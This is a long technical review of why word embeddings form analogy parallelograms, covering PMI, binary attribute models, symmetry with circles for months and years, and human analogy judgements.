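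The division into errors uses counts of three words together, such as *crown* near both *king* and *woman*, but word2vec learns only from pairs. When we add up all the errors, the three-word terms cancel and only the PMI values remain. Two texts could therefore have the same pair counts, and so the same parallelograms, but very different paraphrase errors. The account explains a parallelogram only if the paraphrase error happens to be small in real text.

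Fournier and Dunbar checked this on text8 with a five-word window. Only 16% of the word sets needed for the BATS analogies, such as {*king*, *woman*}, ever occurred within a single window, and the errors are undefined for the rest. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window still reached the usual level on BATS.

Fournier and Dunbar tested how closely the two word sets in a real analogy paraphrase each other, in cases where the paraphrase errors were defined. They formed about 100 million two-word sets from the 10,000 most frequent words and ranked them by paraphrase error from the first set. If small paraphrase error explained the parallelograms, the correct second set should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation.

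These ranks are a harsh measure because Fournier and Dunbar replace zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁵, so a context word that occurs near one set but never near the other counts as an error of about 34.5. Twelve such words give an error vector of length 120, which is typical of the lengths they report for grammatical forms. In a small corpus, many of the zeros must be due to chance. Allen and Hospedales foresaw the problem and assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid it. The stronger objection is that word2vec solved analogies whose sets never occurred together in its training text.

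Fournier and Dunbar did find some support for another assumption in the paraphrase account, that word2vec vectors are roughly a linear function of the PMI lists. The correlation between the vectors predicted by such a function and the real ones averaged 0.643, and was 0.825 for *king*.

### Words as lists of attributes

The ratio condition describes what the text must look like, but doesn't explain why a text would look like that. Korchinski and colleagues propose a reason. Each word has a list of d attributes, such as royal or not and female or male, and each attribute has the value +1 or −1. Every attribute affects which words occur together, independently of the others. The co-occurrence ratio is then a product with one factor per attribute:

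M(i, j) = P⁽¹⁾(i, j) × P⁽²⁾(i, j) × … × P⁽ᵈ⁾(i, j).

In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s if the two words share the value and 1 − s if they don't, where the strength s is between 0 and 1. Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender 0.2. *King* and *queen* share royalty but not gender, so M is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

| | *man* | *woman* | *king* | *queen* |
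|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *woman* | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *king* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| *queen* | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Dividing the *king* row by the *queen* row gives 1.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67, and dividing the *man* row by the *woman* row gives the same four numbers. The ratio condition therefore holds exactly. It always does in this model, because the royalty factor cancels and leaves only the gender factor. (Exchanging male and female throughout also leaves the table unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry of these statistics, whatever the offsets do.)

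The table has a block structure called a Kronecker product. It consists of four copies of the small gender table, multiplied by 1.5 where the two words match in royalty and by 0.5 where they don't. This structure makes the table's eigenvectors easy to find. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

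| Eigenvector | *man* | *woman* | *king* | *queen* | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

To get word vectors with K entries, Korchinski and colleagues keep the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and scale each to a length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. Each word's vector consists of its entries in these K scaled eigenvectors. K = 3 leaves out the royalty × gender eigenvector. The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are then both (0, 0, 0.89), so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

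With K = 4, the offsets become (0, 0, 0.89, −0.63) and (0, 0, 0.89, 0.63), which are about 71 degrees apart. The vectors now reproduce M exactly and the ratio condition still holds, but the vectors no longer form a parallelogram. This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which requires vectors that reproduce PMI, the logarithm of M.

### Why the logarithm helps

Taking the logarithm turns the product of attribute factors into a sum. Each term in the sum depends on one attribute only, so no combination such as royalty × gender can appear. Writing αᵢ,ₖ for the value of attribute k for word i, Korchinski and colleagues show that

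log M(i, j) = δ + Σₖ ηₖ(αᵢ,ₖ + αⱼ,ₖ) + Σₖ γₖ αᵢ,ₖ αⱼ,ₖ,

where δ, ηₖ and γₖ are constants that depend on the strengths and on how common each value is. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is then a constant plus a weighted sum of attribute values. The word vectors have the same form, which mathematicians call affine:

**w**ᵢ = **u**₀ + αᵢ,₁ **u**₁ + … + αᵢ,d **u**_d.

Changing a word from male to female changes its gender α from −1 to +1, which adds 2**u** to its vector whatever the word's other attributes are, so all gender offsets are equal. With PMI, this is true however strong the attributes are, but with M, the parallelograms are near-perfect only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and each vector has at most d + 1 entries.

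Korchinski and colleagues compared the two versions on the Google set, using Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. Vectors built from log M did better than vectors built from M, as the model predicts. (They added 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm, to avoid the logarithm of zero.)

Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, found a similar effect with raw counts. They used Wikipedia counts for 1,487 words, including every word in the Google set. They solved under 6% of the analogies with rows of raw counts and about 40% with rows of logarithms. Compressing each row of logarithms to 300 entries raised accuracy to 61%. Torii and colleagues explain the first increase more simply, by arguing that logarithms stop very frequent words like *the* from dominating the cosine. The increase therefore agrees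 with the attribute model but isn't strong evidence for it.

Torii and colleagues used an artificial corpus of 24 three-word sentences, such as "king wear tie", containing eight words for people that differ in sex, royalty and number. When all the sentences were equally likely, the count vectors of the eight words formed a parallelepiped, the three-dimensional version of a parallelogram. When the sentences had random probabilities, the vectors formed no parallelograms, even though the vocabulary and grammar were the same. They prove that the parallelepiped appears in the counts exactly when the 24 probabilities fall into six groups of four equal ones. For instance, all four male words must be equally likely to occur with *tie*.

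### How many entries a vector needs

In the royal example, vectors with two entries keep only the constant and royalty eigenvectors. *Man* and *woman* then have the same vector, as do *king* and *queen*, so the analogy has no unique answer. A third entry adds gender, which separates *man* from *woman* and *king* from *queen*. Strong attributes have large eigenvalues and enter first, so some analogies should start working with fewer entries than others. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) find in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that models much like word2vec also learn such directions one at a time during training.

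With M, combinations of strong attributes can enter the vectors before weak attributes do. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the combination of the first two has strength 0.72 and enters before the third. The vectors then gain a distorting entry before they contain all the attributes, which lowers accuracy. With log M, accuracy in simulations by Korchinski and colleagues reached 100% once the vectors had as many entries as there were attributes, and stayed there. On Wikipedia, accuracy with log M rose with the number of entries and then levelled off. In both cases, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word and did not mention excluding the input words.

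An earlier theory by Sanjeev Arora and others assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which would make the eigenvalues of the PMI table equal. Korchinski and colleagues find that the eigenvalues vary widely, as they do in their model when attributes differ in strength.

### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Real counts won't follow a product formula exactly. Korchinski and colleagues tested the effect of such deviations by adding a random number of typical size σ to each PMI value in the model. Accuracy remained excellent even when σ was about 1. Noise of that size multiplies or divides a typical co-occurrence ratio by 2.7.

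Attributes affect the whole table in a coordinated way, while random errors mostly cancel. With N words, an attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to N, but the largest eigenvalue due to noise grows only as 2σ√N, so quadrupling the vocabulary doubles the ratio between them. Noise does damage when vectors have too many entries, because the extra entries contain only noise. In the model, analogies break down at roughly √N/σ entries, which is 16 for 256 words and σ = 1. This may partly explain why 300-entry GloVe vectors did worse than 100-entry ones in Schluter's open test.

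A bigger worry is that the model needs a word for every combination of attributes. Twelve attributes give 4,096 combinations, and no language has a word for each. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, removing more than 97% of the table, and added some noise. Analogies among the remaining words still worked very well once the vectors had at least twelve entries.

Gaps in a real vocabulary aren't random, since royal words nearly all refer to people and no English word is both a plural noun and a past-tense verb. Without noise, these gaps don't affect the parallelograms among the remaining words, because removing a word leaves the PMI values of the others unchanged and their vectors still affine in the attributes. With noise, the gaps could matter, because attributes that usually occur together are harder to tell apart. Korchinski and colleagues' analysis of missing words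 assumes that the remaining words are a random sample.

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed the co-occurrences of a relation's own pairs, such as *France* with *Paris*, from the training text. Surprisingly, analogy accuracy fell only slightly. Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries of the Wikipedia PMI table to zero and also found little loss. In their model, this changes one entry in each word's row, and the rest of the row still reflects the word's attributes.

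The ratio condition compares how often *king* and *queen* occur near *he*, *she*, *beard*, *dress* and thousands of other words, so their occurrences near each other are a tiny part of the evidence.

The result is harder to explain with csPMI. If *king* never occurs near *queen*, csPMI for the pair is minus infinity, and the theorem would require an infinitely long offset. This doesn't refute the theorem, because its assumption of exact vectors no longer holds. But the analogy still holds without a finite csPMI to determine the offset's length, so csPMI looks more like a consequence of a regular relation than its cause.

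### What doesn't fit binary attributes

Korchinski and colleagues test the model by comparing its consequences with data from Wikipedia. They don't assign attributes to real words or check directly that the effects multiply, and the ratio condition is built into the model. Without noise, the model's gender offsets would all have a cosine of 1 with each other, while even the grammatical offsets in word2vec average about 0.30. Real text must therefore differ greatly from the idealized model, because of noise, interacting attributes or both.

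Words with several meanings are one problem for the model, because *bank* would need different attributes for rivers and for money. Neutral words are easier to include. The model can be extended to let an attribute be 0, so that *doctor* need not be male or female. The contrast between male and female keeps its strength, and a second direction separates neutral words from gendered ones. A neutral word is then equally far from its male and female counterparts, as a gender mirror would require.

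Relations in which several words share an answer can't be described as changing one attribute, because such a change pairs each word with exactly one other. Months, years and places vary along a scale instead of having one of two values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive circles and curves for them in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

Hypernymy fails for a different reason. The difference between *bird* and *fish* applies only to animals, not to *tree* or *flower*, so it can't be an attribute that every word has. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) replaces the list of attributes with WordNet's tree of hypernyms and finds that words co-occur less the further apart they are in the tree. For a small tree of organisms, each extra step cuts the average of a measure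 close to PMI by about 70%.

Nava and Wyart prove from this pattern that the main directions of the embedding split the tree from coarse to fine. One separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They confirmed this in word2vec-style vectors. *Organism* lies midway between plants and animals along the first of these directions, so the steps from *organism* to *animal* and to *plant* go opposite ways along it. The two steps may share a small component, because another direction depends only on a word's level in the tree.

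## When a symmetry of word statistics gives a parallelogram and when it gives a circle

In the royal table built from binary attributes, swapping *man* with *woman* and *king* with *queen* changes no entry, so the swap is a symmetry of the word statistics. The vectors come from the same table, so the symmetry acts on them as an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The symmetry alone does not determine whether the vectors form a parallelogram.

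### From a relabelling to an orthogonal matrix

Suppose a relabelling π sends each word i to the word π(i) and leaves every dot product between word vectors unchanged:

**w**_π(i) · **w**_π(j) = **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ for all i and j.

Then a single orthogonal matrix R takes every **w**ᵢ to **w**_π(i). To construct it, let R send any weighted sum of word vectors to the same weighted sum of the relabelled vectors:

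R(c₁**w**₁ + … + cₙ**w**ₙ) = c₁**w**_π(1) + … + cₙ**w**_π(n).

The definition of R could fail only if two different weighted sums give the same point and R sends them to different points. The squared length of a weighted sum is Σ cᵢcⱼ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ), which depends only on the weights and the dot products, so the sums on the two sides of the definition have the same length. If two weighted sums give the same point, their difference has length zero, so the difference between their images also has length zero and the images are the same. R is therefore a linear map that preserves lengths. It can be defined to leave vectors at right angles to all the word vectors unchanged.

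This proof doesn't rely on anything specific to words. *Calculating the symmetry number of flexible sphere clusters* (2018) proves the same result for clusters of spheres, where R rotates or reflects the cluster. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) proves the closely related result that two invertible linear maps of an embedding give the same dot products exactly when they differ by an orthogonal matrix. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes R out explicitly for word vectors of length one at right angles to each other. In that case every relabelling of the vocabulary preserves the dot products, even one that swaps *banana* with *Tuesday*, so we learn nothing about language from the existence of R. The result is informative only when the dot products reflect how words are used.

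To apply it to text, we need the dot products between word vectors to have the same symmetry as the table. An embedding keeps the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A relabelling that leaves the table unchanged turns each eigenvector into one with the same eigenvalue, so it can mix only eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. The embedding must therefore keep either all the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue or none of them.

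If the cut keeps only one of two equally strong eigenvectors, there may be no matrix that carries out a symmetry on the word vectors. For example, if royalty and gender are equally strong, swapping *woman* with *king* and leaving *man* and *queen* in place is a symmetry of the table, and it turns the gender eigenvector into the royalty eigenvector. Vectors with two entries can keep only one of these. If they keep royalty, *man* and *woman* have the same vector, but *man* and *king* don't. A matrix for the swap would have to send that shared vector both to itself and to the vector for *king*, which is impossible. Karkada and colleagues rule out such cuts by assumption in one of their proofs.

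They also describe a complication for methods such as word2vec, which learn a second vector for each word as a neighbour of other words. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix leaves the fit unchanged, as long as the neighbour vectors change to compensate. A symmetry of the table therefore acts on the word vectors as an invertible matrix, but not necessarily an orthogonal one. Karkada and colleagues show that training leads to an orthogonal matrix if the neighbour vectors start as a rotated copy of the word vectors.

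In either case the matrix fixes the origin, and applying it twice has the same effect as relabelling twice. If a gender swap is a symmetry of the statistics, applying its matrix twice therefore returns every word vector to where it started, which no nonzero translation can do.

### Symmetry without a parallelogram

Take two balanced attributes, royalty α₁ and gender α₂, each with strength s. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, embedding the co-occurrence ratios M with all four eigenvectors gives

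**w** = (1, √s α₁, √s α₂, s α₁α₂).

To check this, multiply out the dot product of two such vectors. With β for the second word's attributes, it is (1 + s α₁β₁)(1 + s α₂β₂), which is exactly M. At s = 0.25 the vectors are:

| Word | α₁ (royalty) | α₂ (gender) | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | −1 | −1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5, 0.25) |
| *woman* | −1 | +1 | (1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.25) |
| *king* | +1 | −1 | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −0.25) |
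| *queen* | +1 | +1 | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25) |

Flipping gender changes the signs of the last two entries, and flipping royalty changes the signs of the second and fourth. Both flips are exact symmetries, and each acts as a half turn. But the four words don't form a parallelogram, which would require *queen* − *king* − *woman* + *man* to be zero. That vector has length 4s, while each offset has length 2√(s + s²). At s = 0.25 the vector is (0, 0, 0, 1), and its length of 1.0 is almost as large as the offset length of 1.12.

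The royalty flip maps the offset from *man* to *woman*, (0, 0, 1, −0.5), to the offset from *king* to *queen*, (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The flip is represented by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves length, so the two offsets have the same length. But the matrix can change an offset's direction, and here it rotates the offset by 53 degrees.

The open test, which allows the input words as answers, does not detect that the offsets differ. It still returns *queen*, because *king* + *woman* − *man* is 1.0 from *queen* and 1.12 from *king*. When s exceeds one third, the offsets are more than 60 degrees apart and the test returns *king*.

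### What the logarithm changes

PMI has exactly the same symmetries as M, because taking the logarithm of every entry keeps equal entries equal. But the product term disappears, leaving vectors of the form

**w** = (constant, √γ α₁, √γ α₂), with γ = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)].

The gap is now zero for every s. The gender flip reverses only one entry, so it has become a mirror reflection, the kind Ishibashi and colleagues tried to learn. On male words, it gives the same result as adding the offset.

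Since M and PMI share their symmetries, something else must decide whether there is a parallelogram. When both flips are symmetries, the dot product of two of the four words depends only on which attributes differ. Write C₀ for the dot product of a word with itself, C_g and C_r for two words that differ in gender or royalty alone, and C_gr for two that differ in both. Expanding the gap gives

(length of gap)² = 4(C₀ + C_gr − C_g − C_r).

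For M at s = 0.25, the sum in brackets is 1.5625 + 0.5625 − 0.9375 − 0.9375 = 0.25, which gives a gap of 1. The effects of the two differences must be additive to give a parallelogram, and symmetry alone doesn't require this.

More symmetry can rule out a parallelogram. If four words are completely interchangeable, C_g, C_r and C_gr are all equal, so the gap is zero only if C₀ equals them too, which would make all four vectors identical. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, analyse interchangeable answers such as *red*, *green* and *blue* after a question about someone's favorite color. They reduce a language model to its last layer and let the vectors entering that layer take any value within a size limit. The best output vectors for such words all have the same length, and the angle between every pair is the same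 and as wide as possible. The vectors for four such words are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so they don't form a parallelogram even though all 24 rearrangements of the words are symmetries.

### A parallelogram without symmetry

The reverse can happen too. Suppose royal words make up only a third of the text and royalty has strength 0.4. The formulas of Korchinski and colleagues then give a factor of 1.4 for two royal words, 0.8 for a royal and an ordinary word, and 1.1 for two ordinary words. Gender stays balanced, with strength 0.25, so its factor is 1.25 for two words of the same gender and 0.75 for two words of different genders.

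Swapping *man* with *king* and *woman* with *queen* is no longer a symmetry, because M is 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05 for *king* and *queen* but 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825 for *man* and *woman*. The PMI vectors of *king* and *man* have lengths 0.79 and 0.68, so no orthogonal matrix can map one to the other.

The parallelogram still holds exactly. With *king* as the neighbour, the PMI of *king* exceeds that of *man* by ln(1.75/1), and the PMI of *queen* exceeds that of *woman* by ln(1.05/0.6). Both differences are 0.56. With *man* as the neighbour, both are −0.32. The gender factor cancels for every neighbour, so multiplying the table by the list (1, −1, −1, 1), for *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, gives zero. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is therefore at right angles to that list, so every entry of the word vectors satisfies the parallelogram equation.

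All four combinations therefore occur:

| Attributes | Vectors built from | Is every flip a symmetry? | Exact parallelogram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both balanced | M | yes | no |
| Both balanced | PMI | yes | yes |
| Royalty unbalanced | M | no | no |
| Royalty unbalanced | PMI | no | yes |

Real attributes are unlikely to be perfectly balanced. For instance, singular nouns are presumably more common than plural ones, so a good parallelogram for plurals would not be evidence that swapping singular and plural is a symmetry of the text.

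### Why the months can't share an offset

Adding the same nonzero offset **b** cannot take every month to the next, because twelve steps lead back to January and 12**b** would have to be zero.

The four seasons are enough to see what. Suppose the dot product of a season with itself is 2, with either neighbouring season 1, and with the opposite season 0. These vectors fit:

- winter (1, 1, 0)
- spring (1, 0, 1)
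- summer (1, −1, 0)
- fall (1, 0, −1)

Advancing one season rotates the last two entries by a quarter turn. The step from winter to spring is (0, −1, 1), and the step from summer to fall is the opposite, (0, 1, −1). The four points form a parallelogram, but the analogy that fits it is "winter is to spring as fall is to summer", with the second pair in reverse seasonal order.

Twelve months evenly spaced on a circle behave the same way. The step from January to February points opposite to the step from July to August, and the twelve steps add up to zero. The average cosine between two different steps is −1/11, so the offset concentration score that Fournier and colleagues use would indicate no common direction, even though a 30-degree rotation takes every month exactly to the next.

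Vector arithmetic works poorly for months. Adding the January-to-February offset to July gives a point whose nearest month is June. When the input words are excluded as answers, the offset finds the next month for only four of the eleven other starting months (February, March, April and November). It can't succeed from December because the right answer, January, is excluded.

### Waves from a table that depends only on distance

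Karkada and colleagues explain why the trained vectors for the months would lie on a circle. They assume that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so it is the same for January and February as for November and December. They call this translation symmetry, where the translation is a shift along the calendar. The corresponding map on the vectors is a rotation.

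Write C(d) for the table entry of two months d months apart. A wave that goes round k times a year is an eigenvector of such a table:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

To see this, write j as i + d and expand the cosine of the sum. The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d). The sine wave with the same k is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Leaving aside a constant and a wave that alternates from month to month, the vector of month m therefore consists of pairs of entries

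√(λₖ/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)), for k = 1, …, 5,

when the eigenvalues are positive. Each pair is a position on a circle, and moving forward a month turns the kth circle by 30k degrees. The condition on cutting dimensions has a plain meaning here. If the embedding keeps the cosine but drops the sine, the circle collapses onto a line, and February and December get the same vector.

In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues find that C falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between months. Slow waves then have larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so the once-a-year circle dominates. Adding a direction from the twice-a-year wave bends the circle into a saddle.

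### The circle in real text

Karkada and colleagues built word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, and the vectors for the months lay on a circle in calendar order. The internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, did too when the researchers gave it prompts of the form "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The researchers also merged phrases such as "January 1" into single words, and the vectors for the 365 dates followed the predicted waves.

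*May* disrupts the pattern in word embeddings because it is mostly a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the plane of the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* kept only the occurrences of *may* next to a number or another month, about 16% of the total. It then measured how closely the symmetry holds in text8, the small Wikipedia corpus. Replacing each entry of the month table with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart preserved 87% of the variation. The typical step was 31 degrees on the main circle, compared with 30 under exact symmetry, and 66 degrees on the twice-a-year circle, compared with 60. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled.

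The symmetry is still only approximate. The main circle's two eigenvalues should be equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59, so the circle is an ellipse, about 17% longer than it is wide. A rotation by 30 degrees doesn't map an ellipse onto itself, though rounding to the nearest month would probably hide the error.

A circle built from co-occurrence counts also has no direction. The count for *March* and *April* is the same as the count for *April* and *March*, so running the year backwards is as good a symmetry as moving it forward. The geometry shows which months are adjacent but not which of two neighbours comes next. Next-word probabilities can capture this order. Du and colleagues consider questions such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?", where the likely answers shift along with the starting day. They prove that the best scores then depend only on the number of days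 from the starting day to the answer, counted in one direction. The dot products among the days' output vectors also depend only on distance around the week, but they are the same in both directions because dot products are symmetric. Du and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in open models such as Mistral-7B.

Shifting and reversing don't commute, which makes it harder still for offsets to represent both. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* treats the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales as words. One symmetry moves every chord up by the same interval. Another, inversion, turns chords upside down and exchanges major with minor. If we invert C major around the note C and then move it up a semitone, we get F sharp minor, but in the other order we get E minor. Requiring the co-occurrence table to have both symmetries preserved 82.2% of its variation,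 almost as much as requiring only the upward shifts (83.0%). The predicted chord vectors matched the real ones with an average cosine of 0.98. The embedding represents this non-commutative group action on the chords with rotations and reflections.

### Years and the open line

Years don't wrap around. In a list from 1700 to 2020, the last year has no successor, so "next year" is only a partial bijection. One might expect a constant offset to work here, since repeated steps no longer have to return to the start.

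The vectors for years lie on a curve because of how co-occurrence falls off as years get further apart. If the vectors for two years d apart have dot product C(d), the squared distance between them is 2(C(0) − C(d)). On a straight line with equal steps, this would grow as d². But C(d) decays towards a constant, so the squared distance levels off and the vectors have to curve. Karkada and colleagues derive the shape, an open loop whose coordinates vary as waves, and find it in Wikipedia vectors and Gemma 2 2B. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles cover them that those years aren't interchangeable with others.

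### Deleting every pair of months

Word vectors can place the months on a circle even without data on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance predicts, which made all 144 month–month entries of the table zero. The 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words still put the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between months came close to the deleted values.

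The information about the months' order must come from other words. *Ski* appears more often with December than with August, and *beach* appears more often with August. In a smaller test, again with the month–month entries deleted, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order. The number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, were not enough to recover it.

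Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a peak time tᵢ in the year. At time t the word's frequency is its average frequency multiplied by 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g is positive near zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

M(i, j) = 1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ). For example, if g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, M is 1.32 for two words with the same peak and 0.68 for words with peaks six months apart. The symmetry now follows from a shared cause and applies to every seasonal word. As with binary attributes, the main eigenvalues grow with the number of words, so deleting 144 entries has little effect.

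The result depends on the vectors having few entries. A model whose vectors had enough entries to fit the edited table exactly would also fit the zeros. Chiang and colleagues found the same robustness for analogies after removing a relation's own pairs.

Seasonal words also show that the month rotation may not map every word to another word. The rotation takes *March* to *April*, but when it moves the vector of *ski* a month later in the year, there may be no word at the new position.

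### Circles and parallelograms in one embedding

Real words have seasons as well as attributes like number. Karkada and colleagues combine the two by multiplying a seasonal factor by one factor for each binary attribute. With PMI, each eigenvector represents either a seasonal wave or a single attribute, so each word's vector has a seasonal part and an attribute part at right angles. Moving a word through the year rotates the seasonal part. Changing singular to plural adds the same offset in any season, so *ski*, *skis*, *beach* and *beaches* could form an exact parallelogram while their seasonal parts lie on a circle.

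So whether a relation gives a constant offset or a rotation depends on whether it changes a two-valued attribute or a position in a cycle. The model assumes that season and attributes are independent, though, and in real text they may not be. (*Skis* may well be more wintry than *ski*.)

### Where the theory stops

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption under which the waves still appear, but they usually can't predict the overall size of the circles, only their relative sizes and frequencies. The exponential curve also poorly fits how often a month occurs near itself. This matters less, because changing that value by the same amount for every month shifts all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the waves.

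The proofs cover word embeddings, not language models, which adjust a word's vector to its context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the months as bare words, *May* stayed out of place in every layer. With the prompt about the month of the year, the distortion faded through the layers, which the theory doesn't explain. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* adds that most families of words may have no such symmetry, and that it chose its examples because their symmetry could be demonstrated.

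A circle in the vectors also doesn't mean that a model computes by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model's vectors for months are arranged in a circle, but it adds six and eight in ordinary base-10 arithmetic to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating August halfway round. It uses the same addition mechanism for other cyclic concepts, and the waves in that mechanism repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps instead of every 12.

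## Parallelograms in human judgement and in large language models

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram in 1973 as a model of how people reason. If it describes analogy itself, people should judge two word pairs to be analogous when their offsets are similar, and a language model that solves analogies may well do so by adding offsets. Neither needs to be true if the parallelogram describes only how some embeddings arrange words.

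### How people compare relations

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, showed people two word pairs and asked how similar the relationships were, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). They used thirty word pairs for each of ten kinds of relation, and compared every pair with every other pair of the same kind. They checked whether the ratings rose with the cosine between the two pairs' offsets in word2vec and GloVe.

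The cosine's performance depended on the relation. It did best on people and their instruments, such as *farmer* : *tractor*. It failed completely on synonyms, on opposites such as *old* : *young*, and on things paired with a quality they lack, such as *fire* : *cold*. For the last two, a measure that also compares the offsets' lengths did better. The cosine failed on synonyms because two words with the same meaning have nearly the same vector, so the offset between them is short and its direction is mostly accidental.

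Better vectors might fix such failures, but no choice of vectors can make a cosine depend on which of the two pairs comes first. Chen and colleagues tested whether people's ratings do by presenting 500 comparisons in both orders, to different participants. The ratings differed significantly at the 5% level for 77 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25. The average rating was 4.76 when people saw *angry* : *smile* and then *exhausted* : *run*, but 2.36 in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair affects which relation people look for in the second. People who see *angry* : *smile* first might think "an angry person doesn't want to smile", which carries over to *exhausted* : *run*, while those who see *exhausted* : *run* first might think "running makes a person exhausted", which doesn't carry over to *angry* : *smile*.

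The excess over chance is about fifty comparisons, or a tenth of the total, so order probably has a large effect on only a minority of them. Still, people's judgements sometimes change when the two sides of a proportion are swapped, even though this symmetry is the most robust of Lepage's axioms.

Chen and colleagues also wrote twelve sets of three word pairs, such as *nurse* : *patient*, *mother* : *baby* and *frog* : *tadpole*. A nurse looks after a patient as a mother looks after a baby, and a mother has a baby as a frog has a tadpole, but a nurse and a patient are not related like a frog and a tadpole. People's similarity ratings fit this pattern, averaging 5.44 for the first and second pairs, 5.43 for the second and third, and 2.99 for the first and third across the twelve sets.

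These ratings are a problem for offsets because *mother* : *baby* has two relations but only one offset. If the two good analogies were exact parallelograms, *nurse* : *patient* :: *frog* : *tadpole* would be one too, because equality between offsets is transitive.

Approximate parallelograms allow a wider range of ratings than exact ones, but how much wider depends on how we turn ratings into distances. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The similarity between the first and third pairs must then be at least the product of the other two similarities. For the nurse, mother and frog, the product is 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68, but the rescaled rating is 0.24. Nine of the twelve sets fell below the minimum by more than sampling error would explain.

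The evidence is weaker if we treat the rescaled ratings as cosines. The angles between the three offsets in the nurse example would then be 41, 27 and 76 degrees, which is still impossible because no angle can be larger than the sum of the other two. But only four of the twelve sets break this rule, two of them by less than three degrees. The order effects don't depend on any such conversion, so they are stronger evidence against a fixed offset for each word pair. Peterson and colleagues note that a parallelogram might still work if the words' vectors changed with context.

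### How people complete analogies

Peterson and colleagues also asked 486 people to complete analogies such as *answer* : *riddle* :: *key* : ?. They collected about thirty answers to each of 858 questions. To predict the answers, they ranked all 2.2 million words in GloVe by their cosine with the fourth corner of the parallelogram. They then ranked the words by their cosine with the third word alone, which ignores the first pair. They did the same with word2vec.

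When similarity to the third word and the parallelogram rule ranked an answer differently, similarity gave the better rank 56.8% of the time with GloVe and 53.9% with word2vec. The parallelogram rule did slightly better on the most frequent answer to each question, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The winning rule ignores half the question. With vectors of length one, the parallelogram rule differs from it only in adding a candidate answer's similarity to the second word and subtracting its similarity to the first. These two terms help if the relation has a consistent offset. Otherwise they add noise, and leaving them out works better. In *lateness* : *hurry* :: *tiredness* : ?, for example, they favor words that resemble *hurry*, but a sensible answer such as *sleep* does not resemble it.

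The other part of the explanation is how people answer. On average, only about half of the participants gave the most common answer, so a good rule also had to predict many less common ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that participants who felt rushed or confused may have relied on word similarity because it is easier to process than a relation.

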